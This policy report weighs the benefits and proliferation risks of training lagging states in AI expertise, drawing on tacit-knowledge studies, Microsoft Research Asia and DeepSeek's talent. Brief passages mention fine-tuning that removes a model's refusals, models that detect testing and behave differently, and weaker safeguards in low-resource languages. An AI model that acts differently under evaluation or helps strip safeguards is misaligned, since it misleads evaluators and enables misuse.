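# International Transfer of AI Training and Expertise: Benefits for Lagging States and Proliferation Risks

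## What AI expertise is and why states want it

The international transfer of AI expertise is the movement of practical AI skills from countries that have many of them to countries that have few. For example, a health official might learn abroad how to test a chatbot before hospitals buy it, or an engineer might spend a year in a foreign laboratory and return home able to build a language model. Diplomats call this capacity building when the aim is to help a state acquire skills, institutions and equipment. The hands-on part, called technical assistance, consists of advice, repair, design work or instruction for a foreign organisation. Both are forms of benefit sharing, which is any deliberate effort to widen international access to AI's resources, systems or profits.

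In this report, a leading state is one that hosts developers of frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable at the time. A lagging state lacks the people, institutions or compute (chips and data-centre capacity) to build, adapt or assess advanced AI on its own. Some rich countries are lagging states too. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which the UN General Assembly established in 2025, concluded that most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the technical expertise to assess frontier models.

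### Training people, training models

The word "training" has two meanings in this field. If a university in Accra teaches thirty engineers to adapt a speech-recognition model to Twi, a Ghanaian language, it is training people. Using computer chips to adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to fit recordings of Twi speakers is model training. For large language models, model training has two stages, which Anthropic's chief science officer outlines in Kaplan (2026), *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In pretraining, the model learns the patterns of a large body of text. In reinforcement learning, it learns to use them for tasks such as writing code or solving science problems. The distinction between training people and training models matters for law because a limit on model training restricts chips and electricity, while a limit on training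 people restricts lectures, visas and apprenticeships.

Teachers of AI pass on know-how, the practical ability to build, adapt, test or run AI systems, whether or not it is written down. Much of it is written down. For example, Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published a free online manual of nearly 100 pages on efficient model training, which draws on more than 4,000 experiments with up to 512 chips, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face explains how train large AI models in the "Ultra-Scale Playbook"*.

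A manual is less help when a model's error rate jumps during training and someone has to decide whether the jump will pass or ruin the run. An engineer who has seen twenty such jumps can often tell, but often can't explain how. This is tacit knowledge, which is hard to write down and which people learn by working beside those who have it. The term comes from the philosopher Michael Polanyi, who remarked that "we can know more than we can tell." *Semantic Web and Creative AI* (Simić, Olarte Martinez, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies this remark to language models. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a later manual from Hugging Face, criticizes published research for leaving out the late-night debugging, the error spikes and the subtle bugs. Tunstall, one of its writers, says in the lecture *The Secrets to Training World-Class LLMs* that most of the decisions that mattered never reach the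 final paper.

Some tacit knowledge can be written down. The playbook recorded some of it, and *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents a method by which language models infer the unstated rules behind experts' decisions and explain them to novices.

### The skill ladder

The number of people trained in AI does not show what they can do, which varies widely. The UN Secretary-General's *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of expertise: building new models, adapting existing ones, and applying AI tools in real settings. Five levels are more useful for thinking about agreements, because they treat evaluation as its own level and separate small-scale model building from frontier work, which needs far more compute. Several levels depend on open-weight models, whose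 trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify.

| Level | What a person can do | What else the work needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Using models | Apply an existing system to a real task and notice when it is wrong | A connection and a device; access to someone else's model |
| 2. Adapting models | Fine-tune a model, that is, continue its model training on a smaller, specialised data set | An open-weight model or a developer's permission; modest rented compute; good local data |
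| 3. Evaluating models | Design and run tests of what a model can do, how it fails and whether its safeguards hold | Access to the model, sometimes to its internals; private test questions; compute for long tests |
| 4. Training small models | Build a model from nothing: choose a design, prepare data, run the computation, repair failures | A cluster of AI chips; a large, clean data set |
| 5. Running frontier model training | Do one part of the work of a large team that plans, tests and carries out the biggest runs | Enormous compute, much of it for experiments; vast data; increasingly, existing frontier models |

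People reach the first level mostly without help from any treaty. According to the World Bank's *Strengthening AI Foundations* (2025), middle-income countries generated more than 40% of ChatGPT's traffic in mid-2025, led by Brazil, India, Indonesia and Viet Nam. Traffic measures access, not competence. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reports that teachers who do not use AI tools most often cite a lack of knowledge and skills as the barrier.

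A modest budget is also enough to adapt a model. According to the panel's November 2026 brief on capacity building, as summarised in Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), this takes open models, rented compute and curated local data, and countries currently invest least in the data. But fine-tuning can also weaken or remove a model's safeguards, and the developer of an open-weight model cannot see this happen or intervene. The second level therefore already carries some risk, because a student who learns to add a language to a model also learns most of the skills needed to remove its refusals.

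Evaluating AI models is hard because a model may have memorised the answers to a public test, or may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Some of the more promising methods examine a model's internal activity for signs of dishonesty, but outsiders can use them on a closed model only if the developer grants access. A state could therefore hire excellent evaluators who lack the access they need to do their work.

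No single person has all the skills needed at the fifth level, so a returning engineer brings home only some of them. *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)*, an essay in the language-model newsletter Interconnects, describes separate teams for reasoning, for the model's character and for the algorithms that refine a model after pretraining, with engineers who must talk constantly to researchers to build tools for the next model. Work at this level is also expensive. In *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), the research group Epoch AI expects frontier companies soon to have data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each, and puts the pay of junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic at around $350,000 a year, against $100,000 to $200,000 at the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

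Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes how AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors. This may let less skilled people do higher-level work. Or it may shift the shortage from skilled people to access to the best models. The UN panel already lists such access as an increasingly important input.

### Expertise among the inputs

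The panel lists computing power, data and engineering talent as the main inputs to AI production. The World Bank similarly lists "four Cs": connectivity, compute, context (its word for data) and competency. Skill appears on every such list, but unlike the other items, it partly replaces one of them.

Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* estimates that better software cuts the compute needed for a given level of capability by a factor of about six each year. At that rate, a developer with a tenth of a leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about fifteen months if it received every software improvement as soon as it was made (log 10 divided by log 6 is roughly 1.3 years). Without any of those improvements, it would need ten times as many chips.

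This calculation is too favorable to the smaller developer, because the leader will have advanced further in those fifteen months and some innovations produce greater gains in larger training runs. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) reports gains in small-model experiments from techniques that do not depend on compute, and concludes that hardware controls are unlikely to stop progress of that kind. Such controls may still slow the advances that need a lot of compute, which are often the largest. Epoch AI doubts that know-how can close a tenfold gap at the frontier, partly because richer companies can also copy their rivals. Expertise seems to matter most at middle levels of capability, where the compute is affordable, while compute seems to mostly determine who can compete at the frontier.

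Skilled people also need somewhere to work. The United Nations report sorts countries into five tiers of AI maturity, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". These tiers are separate from the skill ladder, which describes individuals. To leave the lowest tier, a country needs a minimum of computing, data, skills and the ability to reuse existing models, as well as a national strategy and a centre to coordinate the effort. An engineer at the fourth level of the skill ladder has good reason to leave a country in the lowest tier because there is little work for them there.

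### Why states want it

Two of the three motives that Clare, Manning and Dennis identify in *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* are growth and self-determination. AI could raise productivity and improve healthcare, farming and schools, but countries that cannot put the systems to work may get these gains late. Guterres warns that countries without capacity of their own also risk becoming "merely consumers of, or resource providers for" technology that others design. A government that relies on foreign models and cloud services has little say over their standards and safeguards, and the supplier can threaten to cut it off.

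The third motive, geopolitical advantage, belongs mainly to the leading states. They can win markets and allies by sharing, and they can make sharing conditional on common safety standards. Clare and colleagues add that sharing might make an AI race less intense by making it less harmful to lose. The motives can conflict, because a leading state that wants influence may prefer to share in ways that keep the recipient dependent, while the recipient hopes to escape dependence. Recipients therefore find training attractive, because the teacher no longer controls the expertise that trained people keep.

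At the UN General Assembly's high-level week in 2026, 135 leaders raised concerns about AI, up from three in 2017, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026). When the Bridgetown summit closed in Barbados that November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres said AI was driving "the biggest transfer of power in the history of humankind" and called on states to begin talks on a multilateral framework for its risks, as reported in allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

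### How skill differs from a shipment of chips

Most existing thinking about controlling AI across borders concerns hardware, and skill differs from hardware in three ways that matter for any agreement.

A state that teaches AI expertise to others keeps that expertise, whereas a state that exports chips gives them up. The teaching state loses some teaching time and may lose part of its lead, but supply does not limit how much expertise it can share. A leading state can teach fifty countries with much the same course.

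Nobody can take back AI expertise once it has been taught. A cloud provider can close an account as soon as a government breaks its promises, and chips wear out and need replacing, but engineers keep what they have learned. Their skills do go stale in a field this fast, so a teacher who stops teaching keeps some leverage, but only over what the student has not yet learned. Companies seem to understand this. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the outside evaluator unusual access, then redacted most of the evidence that the evaluator had found most informative, saying it could speed up other developers.

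Holders of AI expertise can teach it to others. Onward transfer occurs when a trained person or state passes skills to someone the original teacher did not agree to teach. The recipient may be an outside actor, which is a state, company or group that the agreement does not bind. An engineer can teach a dozen colleagues without losing any expertise, whereas the owner of a chip has to give it up to pass it on. Engineers can also choose to move, which hardware cannot do, so programmes that train them have a retention rate. This is the share of trained people who stay in or return to the state that the programme aimed to help.

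### Two aims in tension

The case for training is that more countries should be able to build, adapt and judge the AI systems their citizens will use anyway. But some of the same skills help people produce or unlock dangerous systems, and those who urge caution argue that the number of people who can do that should stay small. Clare and colleagues find this conflict throughout the sharing of development resources, which does the most for self-determination but also raises the most serious concerns about proliferation.

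The first danger is misuse, in which people with little expertise use advanced AI for cyberattacks, biological weapons or fraud. The second is loss of control, in which a highly autonomous system acts against its instructions and nobody can reliably stop it.

Neither aim overrides the other, and the balance between them depends on facts. How much AI skill can people learn from manuals and models, and how much still requires a teacher? What does a lagging state gain from training if it has few chips, and do the people it sends abroad come back? Which programmes and agreements already exist, and what do they teach? How often do skills pass to outside actors, and did civilian nuclear training, the closest precedent with a long record, help states work towards nuclear weapons? The balance also depends on legal and diplomatic questions. What may governments already forbid their citizens to teach?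 Does an offer of training persuade states to join an agreement and stay in it? Which limits on teaching could an inspector check?

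## How expertise crosses borders

The value of a foreign teacher depends on how much of a skill people can learn without one. If people could learn the skill from papers and code alone, a lagging state would gain little by sending students abroad, and a leading state would protect little by turning them away. Sociologists of science have studied this question since the 1970s, mostly in physics.

### The laser that nobody built from papers

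In 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, and physicists elsewhere set out to build their own. The parts cost at most about £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) used the laser to study how skill spreads. He found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, interviewed their staff in 1971, and later visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. He could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the skill by whether its laser fired.

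Nobody Collins spoke to had built a TEA laser from written sources alone, though several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned a laboratory with a working laser, or had taken in someone who had worked at one. Often a visit wasn't enough, and the builders went home, failed and called again. In a later Physics Today *Q&A*, Collins explains one of the failures. The connection between a large capacitor and the top electrode had to be short. People who had seen a working laser built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, but those who had only a circuit diagram put the heavy capacitor on the bench, and their lasers never fired.

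The teachers did not fully understand the laser either. One source laboratory supplied equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that they had to be machined very precisely, which one learner found impossible. Another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimates that cooperation could have saved about six months and £2,000 in this case.

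The British universities rarely helped each other, mainly because they felt they were competing. One scientist told Collins that he gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." A government laboratory did teach freely, but it was far enough ahead to have little to fear from its pupils. Even there, enquiries became a burden. One of the laser's inventors lost a full year of development work to lectures and conferences, which suggests that teaching can take up more than a few hours of a leader's staff time.

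Seven laboratories and one device are a small sample, and Collins did not rule out learning from papers. Towards the end of his study, a journal published unusually full instructions, with scale drawings and part numbers. An American group that decided to follow them began by telephoning the authors. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) describes a longer delay, in which Western groups took about twenty years to repeat Russian physicists' measurements of how slowly a vibrating sapphire crystal loses energy. Collins attributes at least part of the delay to missing tacit knowledge.

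In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) concluded that nuclear weapons would be partly "uninvented" if all design work stopped and no new generation learned it, and that a state that wanted them again would have to redo much of the work. They based this on the history of how nuclear weapons developed and spread, and on designers' recollections. In a summary for The Independent, they write that the physicist Eugene Wigner advised a colleague not to join Los Alamos, the wartime bomb laboratory, because designing the bomb would be too easy. The laboratory eventually needed several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

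The Nth Country Experiment, described in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, is a well-known case on the other side. An American weapons laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons background to produce a credible bomb design using only unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they did not have to build the bomb, and a state needs more than a design. Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* lists other requirements, including processing plants, specialists in materials and electronics, and institutions that can manage a large construction project. Documents may therefore be enough to produce a good plan but not to carry it out.

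### What AI recipes leave out

Software should be easier to transfer than lasers because an engineer who copies a program gets all of it, while a written description of a laser may omit a detail of the wiring. But a large model-training run also depends on a data set and on thousands of chips in a particular building, which a paper doesn't provide.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has published unusually detailed papers along with its models' parameters. *The DeepSeek Series*, an overview of those papers, explains that large training runs can be stable, but only with carefully chosen settings, such as the learning rate (how much each step changes the parameters) and the batch size (how much data the model processes per step). Engineers also have to design the model and the data centre together, and the best balance between model size and amount of data depends on the data's quality. A reader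 with different data and chips therefore has to repeat some of DeepSeek's experiments instead of just copying its numbers.

Published recipes also tend to leave out the failures, as the Hugging Face engineers complained. One of the Canadian laser builders similarly told Collins that physicists publish enough to prove they succeeded, but too little for a reader to repeat the work.

It is hard to say how much this matters for AI. Most of the testimony comes from people who build models, and they may overrate their own craft, just as retired weapon designers may overrate theirs. Better evidence would come from a study like Collins's, which compared groups that worked only from papers with groups that hired someone from the original team.

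### The channels compared

The table lists eight channels. Its levels come from the skill ladder, from using models (1) to running frontier model training (5). The entries are rough judgments rather than measurements.

| Channel | What goes in | Levels it can reach | Tacit knowledge | Time | Who can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree abroad | Teaching, supervised research, a university's computers | 1–4 | High in a research degree, low in lectures | 1–6 years | University, funder, host state through visas |
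| Short course | Lectures and exercises | 1–2, with an introduction to 3 | Low | Days to weeks | Organiser, either government |
| Fellowship or secondment | A place in a working team | 2–4, or part of 5 at a frontier developer | High | Months to 2 years | Host organisation, employer, host state |
| Joint laboratory | Staff, money and equipment from two organisations | 2–4 | High if the partners work side by side | Years | Either partner, either government |
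| Foreign company's research centre | Managers, tools and salaries from abroad; local recruits | 2–4, or part of 5 | High | Years | Company, either government |
| Hired adviser | An expert's time on the client's own problem | Up to the adviser's level, if the client has the equipment | High but narrow | Weeks to years | Adviser, adviser's employer or government |
| Papers with open code | Text, programs, sometimes model parameters | 1–4, for readers with related skills | Low | Minutes to copy, months to make work | Authors before publication, nobody afterwards |
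| AI models | Explanations, code, finished tasks | 1–4, with help at 5 | Disputed | Minutes to months | Developer of a closed model; nobody, once people have downloaded an open-weight model |

A degree is slow, but it builds the general competence that quicker channels require. Students gain tacit knowledge mostly by doing research alongside a supervisor. The Washington Times (2025) gives examples of Chinese AI leaders who learned this way, including a co-founder of SenseTime and the dean of an AI institute at Fudan University, both with doctorates from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Universities seldom have enough compute for a frontier training run, so a graduate who wants to reach the fifth level usually has to join a company.

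Short courses resemble the visits that Collins's laser builders made. The number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on how much relevant skill it already had. The same course may therefore be enough for an experienced software engineer and nearly useless for an official who has never written a program. Organisers could probably improve most courses cheaply by keeping the teachers available by phone for a year afterwards, because many questions arise only when something breaks after the learner has returned home.

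On a secondment, the learner is present when things break. Four of the twelve skill transfers that Collins mapped involved someone moving for a long period. Secondments are also a good way to learn evaluation, because much of the skill is noticing when a test result looks wrong. But the host decides what a secondee sees, and a company can welcome a foreign engineer while keeping them away from its largest training runs.

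Hired advisers travel to the client and work on the client's own machines, which helps if those machines differ from the teacher's. Two Canadian firms that bought rights to the TEA laser also received engineers' drawings and continuing consultancy, and went on to manufacture it. But if an adviser fixes a problem alone, the client's engineers don't learn the skill. To learn it, they have to do the work with the adviser, even if that is slower.

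Joint laboratories can let experts from two countries work side by side for years. *Mapping U.S. Multinationals' Global AI R&D Activity* (Heston and Zwetsloot, 2020) mentions one that Microsoft set up in Shanghai with a Chinese state-owned company to develop AI products for the region. Looser collaboration is far more common. According to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025), American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other pair of countries. The Star's *In the AI race, Chinese talent still drives American research* (2025) reports that Meta alone has written at least 28 prominent papers with Chinese organisations since 2018. Writing a joint paper takes much less contact than working in a joint laboratory, so the number of joint papers is a poor measure of how much tacit knowledge researchers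 share.

Governments mostly leave it to researchers to vet their foreign partners. Bucknall and colleagues describe national guidance under which academics check a partner's military links and consult sanctions lists. Rivalry may limit these channels more than the rules do, since a partner who fears being overtaken can answer every question without volunteering anything more.

Companies' foreign research centres are unevenly spread. Heston and Zwetsloot counted 62 AI laboratories belonging to Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft in 2019. About two thirds were outside the United States, but only four were in Africa and none in Latin America. They also found that 68 percent of AI staff at six large American companies, including these four, worked inside the United States. Most laboratories in North America and Europe did some basic research, while those in countries such as India and Israel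 mostly did applied research or product development. Companies chose their sites mainly for access to talent. Foreign centres can therefore improve the skills of engineers in states that already have good ones, but they probably won't open in states with hardly any.

### Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing

The best-known case is Microsoft Research Asia, which Microsoft opened in Beijing in 1998. Xconomy's *Microsoft Research Asia Turns 10* reports that by 2008 the laboratory had about 350 full-time researchers and engineers and had hosted 2,500 student interns. The interns matter more here because they far outnumbered the staff employed at any one time, and most of them could do supervised research without leaving China.

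MacroPolo's *Who Benefits From American AI Research in China?* (2019) traces the careers of four researchers who worked or interned at Microsoft's research laboratory in Beijing. Their 2015 paper introduced ResNet, a technique for building neural networks with many more layers, and became the most cited paper in any academic field over the following years. All four had earned their degrees at Chinese universities, one of them in Hong Kong, and none appears to have lived or worked outside China before then. After they left the laboratory, one joined Facebook in California, two joined the Chinese computer-vision company Megvii, and one co-founded a self-driving car company in Beijing. Other alumni became Alibaba's chief technology officer and Baidu's president. In Microsoft's account of the laboratory's first twenty years, a senior director calls its alumni network "one of our greatest contributions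 to Chinese R&D."

The laboratory's own contribution is harder to judge, because it stood next to Tsinghua University and recruited some of the strongest students in the country, many of whom would have done well anywhere. MacroPolo judges that China's AI sector would have developed much later if Microsoft had never come, but is far less sure what would have happened if Washington had forced the laboratory to close in 2012. The ResNet team might have moved to Seattle, or to Baidu, which opened its own deep-learning institute in 2013. On this account, stopping the transfer of expertise would have had the most effect in the early years, when few people in Washington worried about Chinese AI.

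MacroPolo's *The Talent* found that nearly half of the students at Chinese universities who won the laboratory's doctoral fellowships in 2009 and 2010 later worked overseas. Microsoft now has a similar centre in Singapore. Microsoft Research's *Singapore lab builds connections, drives frontier research in year one* (2026) describes closer ties with government, universities and industry, but one year is too short to show where the centre's people will go on to work.

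### Where DeepSeek's researchers learned

DeepSeek is a test of whether a frontier developer still needs people who studied abroad. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) used OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, to trace the institutions of the 223 researchers who wrote the company's first five papers. In June 2026 they expanded this to seven papers and 356 authors in an update for the Hoover Institution.

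| | First five papers (2025 count) | Seven papers (2026 count) |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
| Authors with known affiliations | 201 | 271 |
| Only ever at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Any affiliation with a US institution | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |

As far as the catalogue shows, over half of the authors with a known record had never worked or studied outside China. Most of those with American ties had returned to China. But in the core group, the 31 people who worked on all seven papers, only ten had purely Chinese careers. Foreign experience may therefore matter more in the core group than among the authors as a whole.

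OpenAlex records the affiliations that researchers print on their publications, so it misses a student who spent two years abroad and published nothing. It also seems to have merged people who share a name. Zegart and Johnston credit one author, Zhenda Xie, with eight years at the University of California, Los Angeles, and at Optica, an optics society. College Towns' *Where did the DeepSeek team study?*, which relied on the authors' own biographies, describes him as having studied entirely in China and interned at Microsoft Research Asia. The 2025 count also gives some authors current affiliations with a children's hospital in Boston and a drug company, which looks like the same error. Errors of this kind make American experience look more common than it was. The figures also include people who were not engineers, since about 30 of the 197 authors that the 2025 study counts on one main paper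 worked on labelling data.

Even a perfect count would miss expertise that crossed the border a generation earlier. *College Towns* raises the possibility that the Chinese professors who taught DeepSeek's engineers had themselves trained in the West. Interns at Microsoft Research Asia also count as home-grown, though an American company taught them. DeepSeek therefore shows that a large country can stop needing foreign teachers for most of its engineers after learning from them for a few decades, not that a country can do without them altogether. By September 2026, more elite AI researchers worked in China than in the United States (Stan, 2026, *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds*).

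DeepSeek also did not depend on veterans. A recruiter told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the company rarely hires people with more than about five years' experience, according to KrASIA's *Fresh faces, bold results*. Three core authors on one of its mathematics papers did the research as doctoral interns. Young engineers apparently learned much of what they needed inside the company. That is consistent with tacit knowledge being important, but it means a local team with enough compute can develop that knowledge itself.

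### AI models as teachers and workers

Anyone with an account can ask an AI model questions that a paper can't answer, such as why their program has failed. Models now transfer expertise in three ways. They tutor, explaining a method in the learner's own language and at the learner's pace. They write code, so an engineer gets a working program without having learned to write it. They also do research tasks, such as planning an experiment, running it and reporting the result. Tutoring makes a person more skilled, while the other two let an organisation do more with the skills it has.

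Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes MacKenzie and Spinardi's definition of explicit knowledge as what can travel by "impersonal means", such as documents and computer files. An AI model is also a computer file, but it can answer questions, so more knowledge can now travel without a person. This is especially true of AI work, because a failing training run produces error logs and measurements that a model can interpret, whereas a circuit diagram doesn't show that someone has misplaced a capacitor. Still, a model can't learn from text what nobody has written down or what companies keep private.

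Open-weight models also carry expertise, because their parameters contain the results of thousands of decisions about data and settings. Someone who adapts such a model benefits from those decisions without learning how to make them. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, by Claire Dennis and colleagues, treats sharing technical talent and sharing access to AI systems as separate kinds of benefit sharing, but sharing a model that can write and repair AI software is partly both.

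Some people conclude that access to models now substitutes for trained people. Anthropic's 2026 measurements partly support this view, since AI systems already do part of the work of building their successors. The 2026 method for inferring the unstated rules behind experts' decisions also partly supports it, because it targets tacit knowledge directly. If this view is right, a lagging state should spend its money on access rather than scholarships, and a leading state that restricted courses while its companies sold capable coding models abroad would leave the faster channel for transferring expertise open.

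Others think that models make skilled people more valuable, because someone has to choose the problem, notice a wrong answer and decide what to do next. The high pay of junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that models have not replaced them. Anthropic would also have had little reason to redact METR's assessment if rivals could get the same knowledge by asking a model. And people need some training before access to a model is of much use to them, as the UN panel's evidence on teachers suggests.

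DeepSeek's growing list of authors is weak evidence for this view. The 2026 count covers two more papers, and adding papers to a cumulative list tends to add names whether or not AI is replacing people.

Most of this evidence comes from companies full of experts, and the two views may hold at different levels of the ladder. Results are fairly easy to check at the second level, and for small models at the fourth, because people can see whether a program runs and count a translation model's mistakes. In these cases, a model can probably replace a good deal of teaching. But frontier runs are so expensive that a wrong decision costs far more than the salary of the person who might have caught it. Simon (2026), writing about competition between the United States and China, argues that skills give a country an advantage only inside institutions that can turn them into knowledge and products. This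 is probably also true of skills that come from a model. AI may let a ministry's five good engineers do work that once took thirty, but the ministry still needs engineers who can tell when a system it has built doesn't work.

Substituting AI for human experts is least convincing for evaluation. A state can use another model to write safety tests for a foreign model and interpret the results, but if the same company built both, the state is relying on that company to check its own work. The state also needs someone who can recognize bad tests.

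## What training gives a state with less capacity

Trained people can do several things for a lagging state besides spotting bad tests, and most of these take less skill and far less money than building a large model. There is fairly good evidence that trained people help a state use and adapt AI, but almost none that they help it build large models.

### Using and buying AI

Most people who gain from AI training will never use it to build anything. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues) cites a review in which AI tools raised productivity by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. Fewer people in poorer countries have a chance at such gains. *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems* (Boechat, 2026) reports that 16.2 percent of working-age people in the Global South used generative AI between April and June 2026, compared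 with 28.8 percent in the Global North. About two billion people were still offline.

People also have to learn when to distrust the tool. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment with 2,784 participants, who were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. In a clinical study, clinicians were about 6 percent worse at finding tumours without AI after several months of working with it. A course for hospital staff should therefore teach them to overrule the system, and they probably need to keep practising without it.

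Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a well-run introduction of AI at Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi. Penda used an OpenAI model to warn clinicians of possible mistakes during visits. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent doctors rated a sample of them. Clinicians with the tool made 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors than those without it. How patients said they felt afterwards did not differ significantly between the two groups, perhaps because most people who visit a primary care clinic get better anyway. OpenAI helped run the study, so it had an interest in the result. Korom and colleagues add that the gains depended on an active effort to get clinicians to use the tool, which took staff who understood both the software and the clinics.

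Buying AI well is a rarer skill, and a government needs only a few people who have it. Suppliers usually charge by the token, a fragment of a word. *Language Model Tokenizers Introduce Unfairness Between Languages* (Petrov et al., 2023) found that the same text could take up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Newer models have narrowed some of these gaps, but a ministry that compares two suppliers' prices per token without counting how many tokens each model uses for its language could still choose the more expensive one. A good buyer also asks where the supplier tested the system, who keeps the patients' data, and what happens if the supplier withdraws the model.

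### Adapting models to local needs

A state whose engineers can adapt models depends less on what foreign companies choose to sell. The UN panel published its brief on capacity building in November 2026, just before the Bridgetown summit. According to Xinhua's summary, countries can use existing systems, run or adapt open models, or build their own, and should choose based on the problem, their resources and their priorities. The panel considers the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models still uncertain. Narrower applications in health and agriculture have already brought documented benefits, according to the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary on the UN Innovation Network's website.

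Local knowledge can improve language technology. A model that has learned a task from examples in one language can often do it in another, and researchers often start from English because it has the most examples. For *MasakhaNER 2.0*, Adelani, Neubig, Ruder and colleagues (2022) worked with Masakhane, a network of African language researchers. Speakers of 20 African languages marked the names of people, places and organisations in news articles. The researchers then tested which starting language worked best for each. Using the best one instead of English raised accuracy by an average of 14 points on a 100-point scale that penalises missed and false names. The gain came from the speakers' labelled data and a better choice of starting language, and did not require a larger model.

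The panel also suggests that countries taking these routes can avoid many of AI's risks. This is plausible for a system that only recognises diseases in cassava leaves, but less so for a general open-weight model that a ministry has fine-tuned, because the model keeps most of its other abilities.

Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* argues that the UN could make poorer countries more dependent by treating AI adoption as a condition of development and favouring private investment in their markets. This criticism applies well to a course that teaches civil servants to use one company's products, but less to teaching engineers to adapt models, because an engineer who can fine-tune one open-weight model can usually fine-tune a competitor's.

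### Testing, regulating and negotiating

A developer has little commercial reason to test its model in a language with few paying customers, so an imported system may go untested in that language unless the importing state tests it. Boechat reports that models perform considerably worse in many African languages than in English or French, and UNIN's summary adds that users can bypass safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. The panel therefore recommends tests that native speakers help write, including tests in dialects.

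Much of the skill is ordinary statistics. If a model gets about half its answers right, a test of 50 randomly chosen questions measures its accuracy only to within about 14 percentage points. A test of 400 questions narrows this to about five. An evaluator who knows this will not recommend one translation system over another just because it got three more sentences right out of 50.

Local tests matter partly because governments see little of developers' own testing. Citizen Digital's *AI capabilities moving faster than ability to measure and govern them* reports the panel's finding that government experts mostly receive whatever test data developers choose to share. The Next Web (2026) reports the panel's warning that poorer countries may be unable to build, inspect or audit the systems they depend on. A trained team with an ordinary paid account can at least check how a closed model behaves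 in the local language, even without access to its internals.

Regulation depends on the same skills, since a rule requiring risk assessments achieves little if nobody can tell a good assessment from a bad one. Boechat cites OECD figures showing that 83 percent of the organization's members, which are mostly rich countries, have a body responsible for governing AI in the public sector, but only 39 percent require a risk assessment before deployment. Wealth alone evidently doesn't produce oversight. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), which covers 135 countries, scores Niger 31.72 for enabling conditions but 3.67 for AI policy. A low policy score may reflect other priorities rather than missing skills, but even a government that copies a foreign AI law needs people to apply it.

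Poorer states also take little part in writing international rules. *Governing AI for Humanity*, the final report of a UN advisory body, examined seven AI initiatives outside the UN and found that 118 countries were party to none of them. Training cannot get a country invited, but it can help its delegates understand what they are signing. If a draft treaty limited model training above a certain amount of computation, for example, delegates would need to know whether any project at home would ever reach the limit, and whether the chips offered in return would be useful without engineers to run them. The United Nations intends the panel's reports to make such complex assessments accessible to every member state. This helps, but delegates from a country such as Bolivia can't learn from a global report what a particular clause would mean for them.

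A dozen good evaluators and advisers could do a great deal for a small country, whereas teaching its health workers to use AI safely means reaching thousands of people. Training a dozen people is cheap, but the programme is fragile because a foreign company could hire the best three.

### Building models

Some lagging states can train small models. Ogueji, Zhu and Lin (2021), in *Small Data? No Problem!*, trained AfriBERTa, a language model for 11 African languages, from scratch on less than one gigabyte of text. It beat two much better-known multilingual models in several of the languages. Speakers of these languages benefited from the model, but the team worked at the University of Waterloo in Canada, so the experience of building it accumulated there.

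The evidence on whether training helps a state build larger models is discouraging. The *International AI Safety Report* (January 2025), by an international team of experts led by Yoshua Bengio, reviewed efforts to close the gap in AI research between rich and poor countries. Technology companies had increasingly invested in skills training in Africa, Latin America and Asia, but the experts found "no evidence that such training improves the production of significant AI models", particularly in low- and middle-income countries.

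This finding is narrow. The experts found that nobody had shown an effect, but they also said there was limited data on what skills training achieves. They measured success by the number of significant models, which is a very demanding standard. Developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a programme could teach ten thousand nurses to catch a chatbot's errors without adding to that number. Counts of research output have a similar bias, because they often cover only leading journals and conferences that publish in English.

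China is a partial counterexample. It was still a middle-income country when DeepSeek published its first papers, and many Chinese researchers, or their teachers, had studied abroad. But China also had large technology companies, data centres and decades to build universities, so its success doesn't show what training could do for a state without these advantages.

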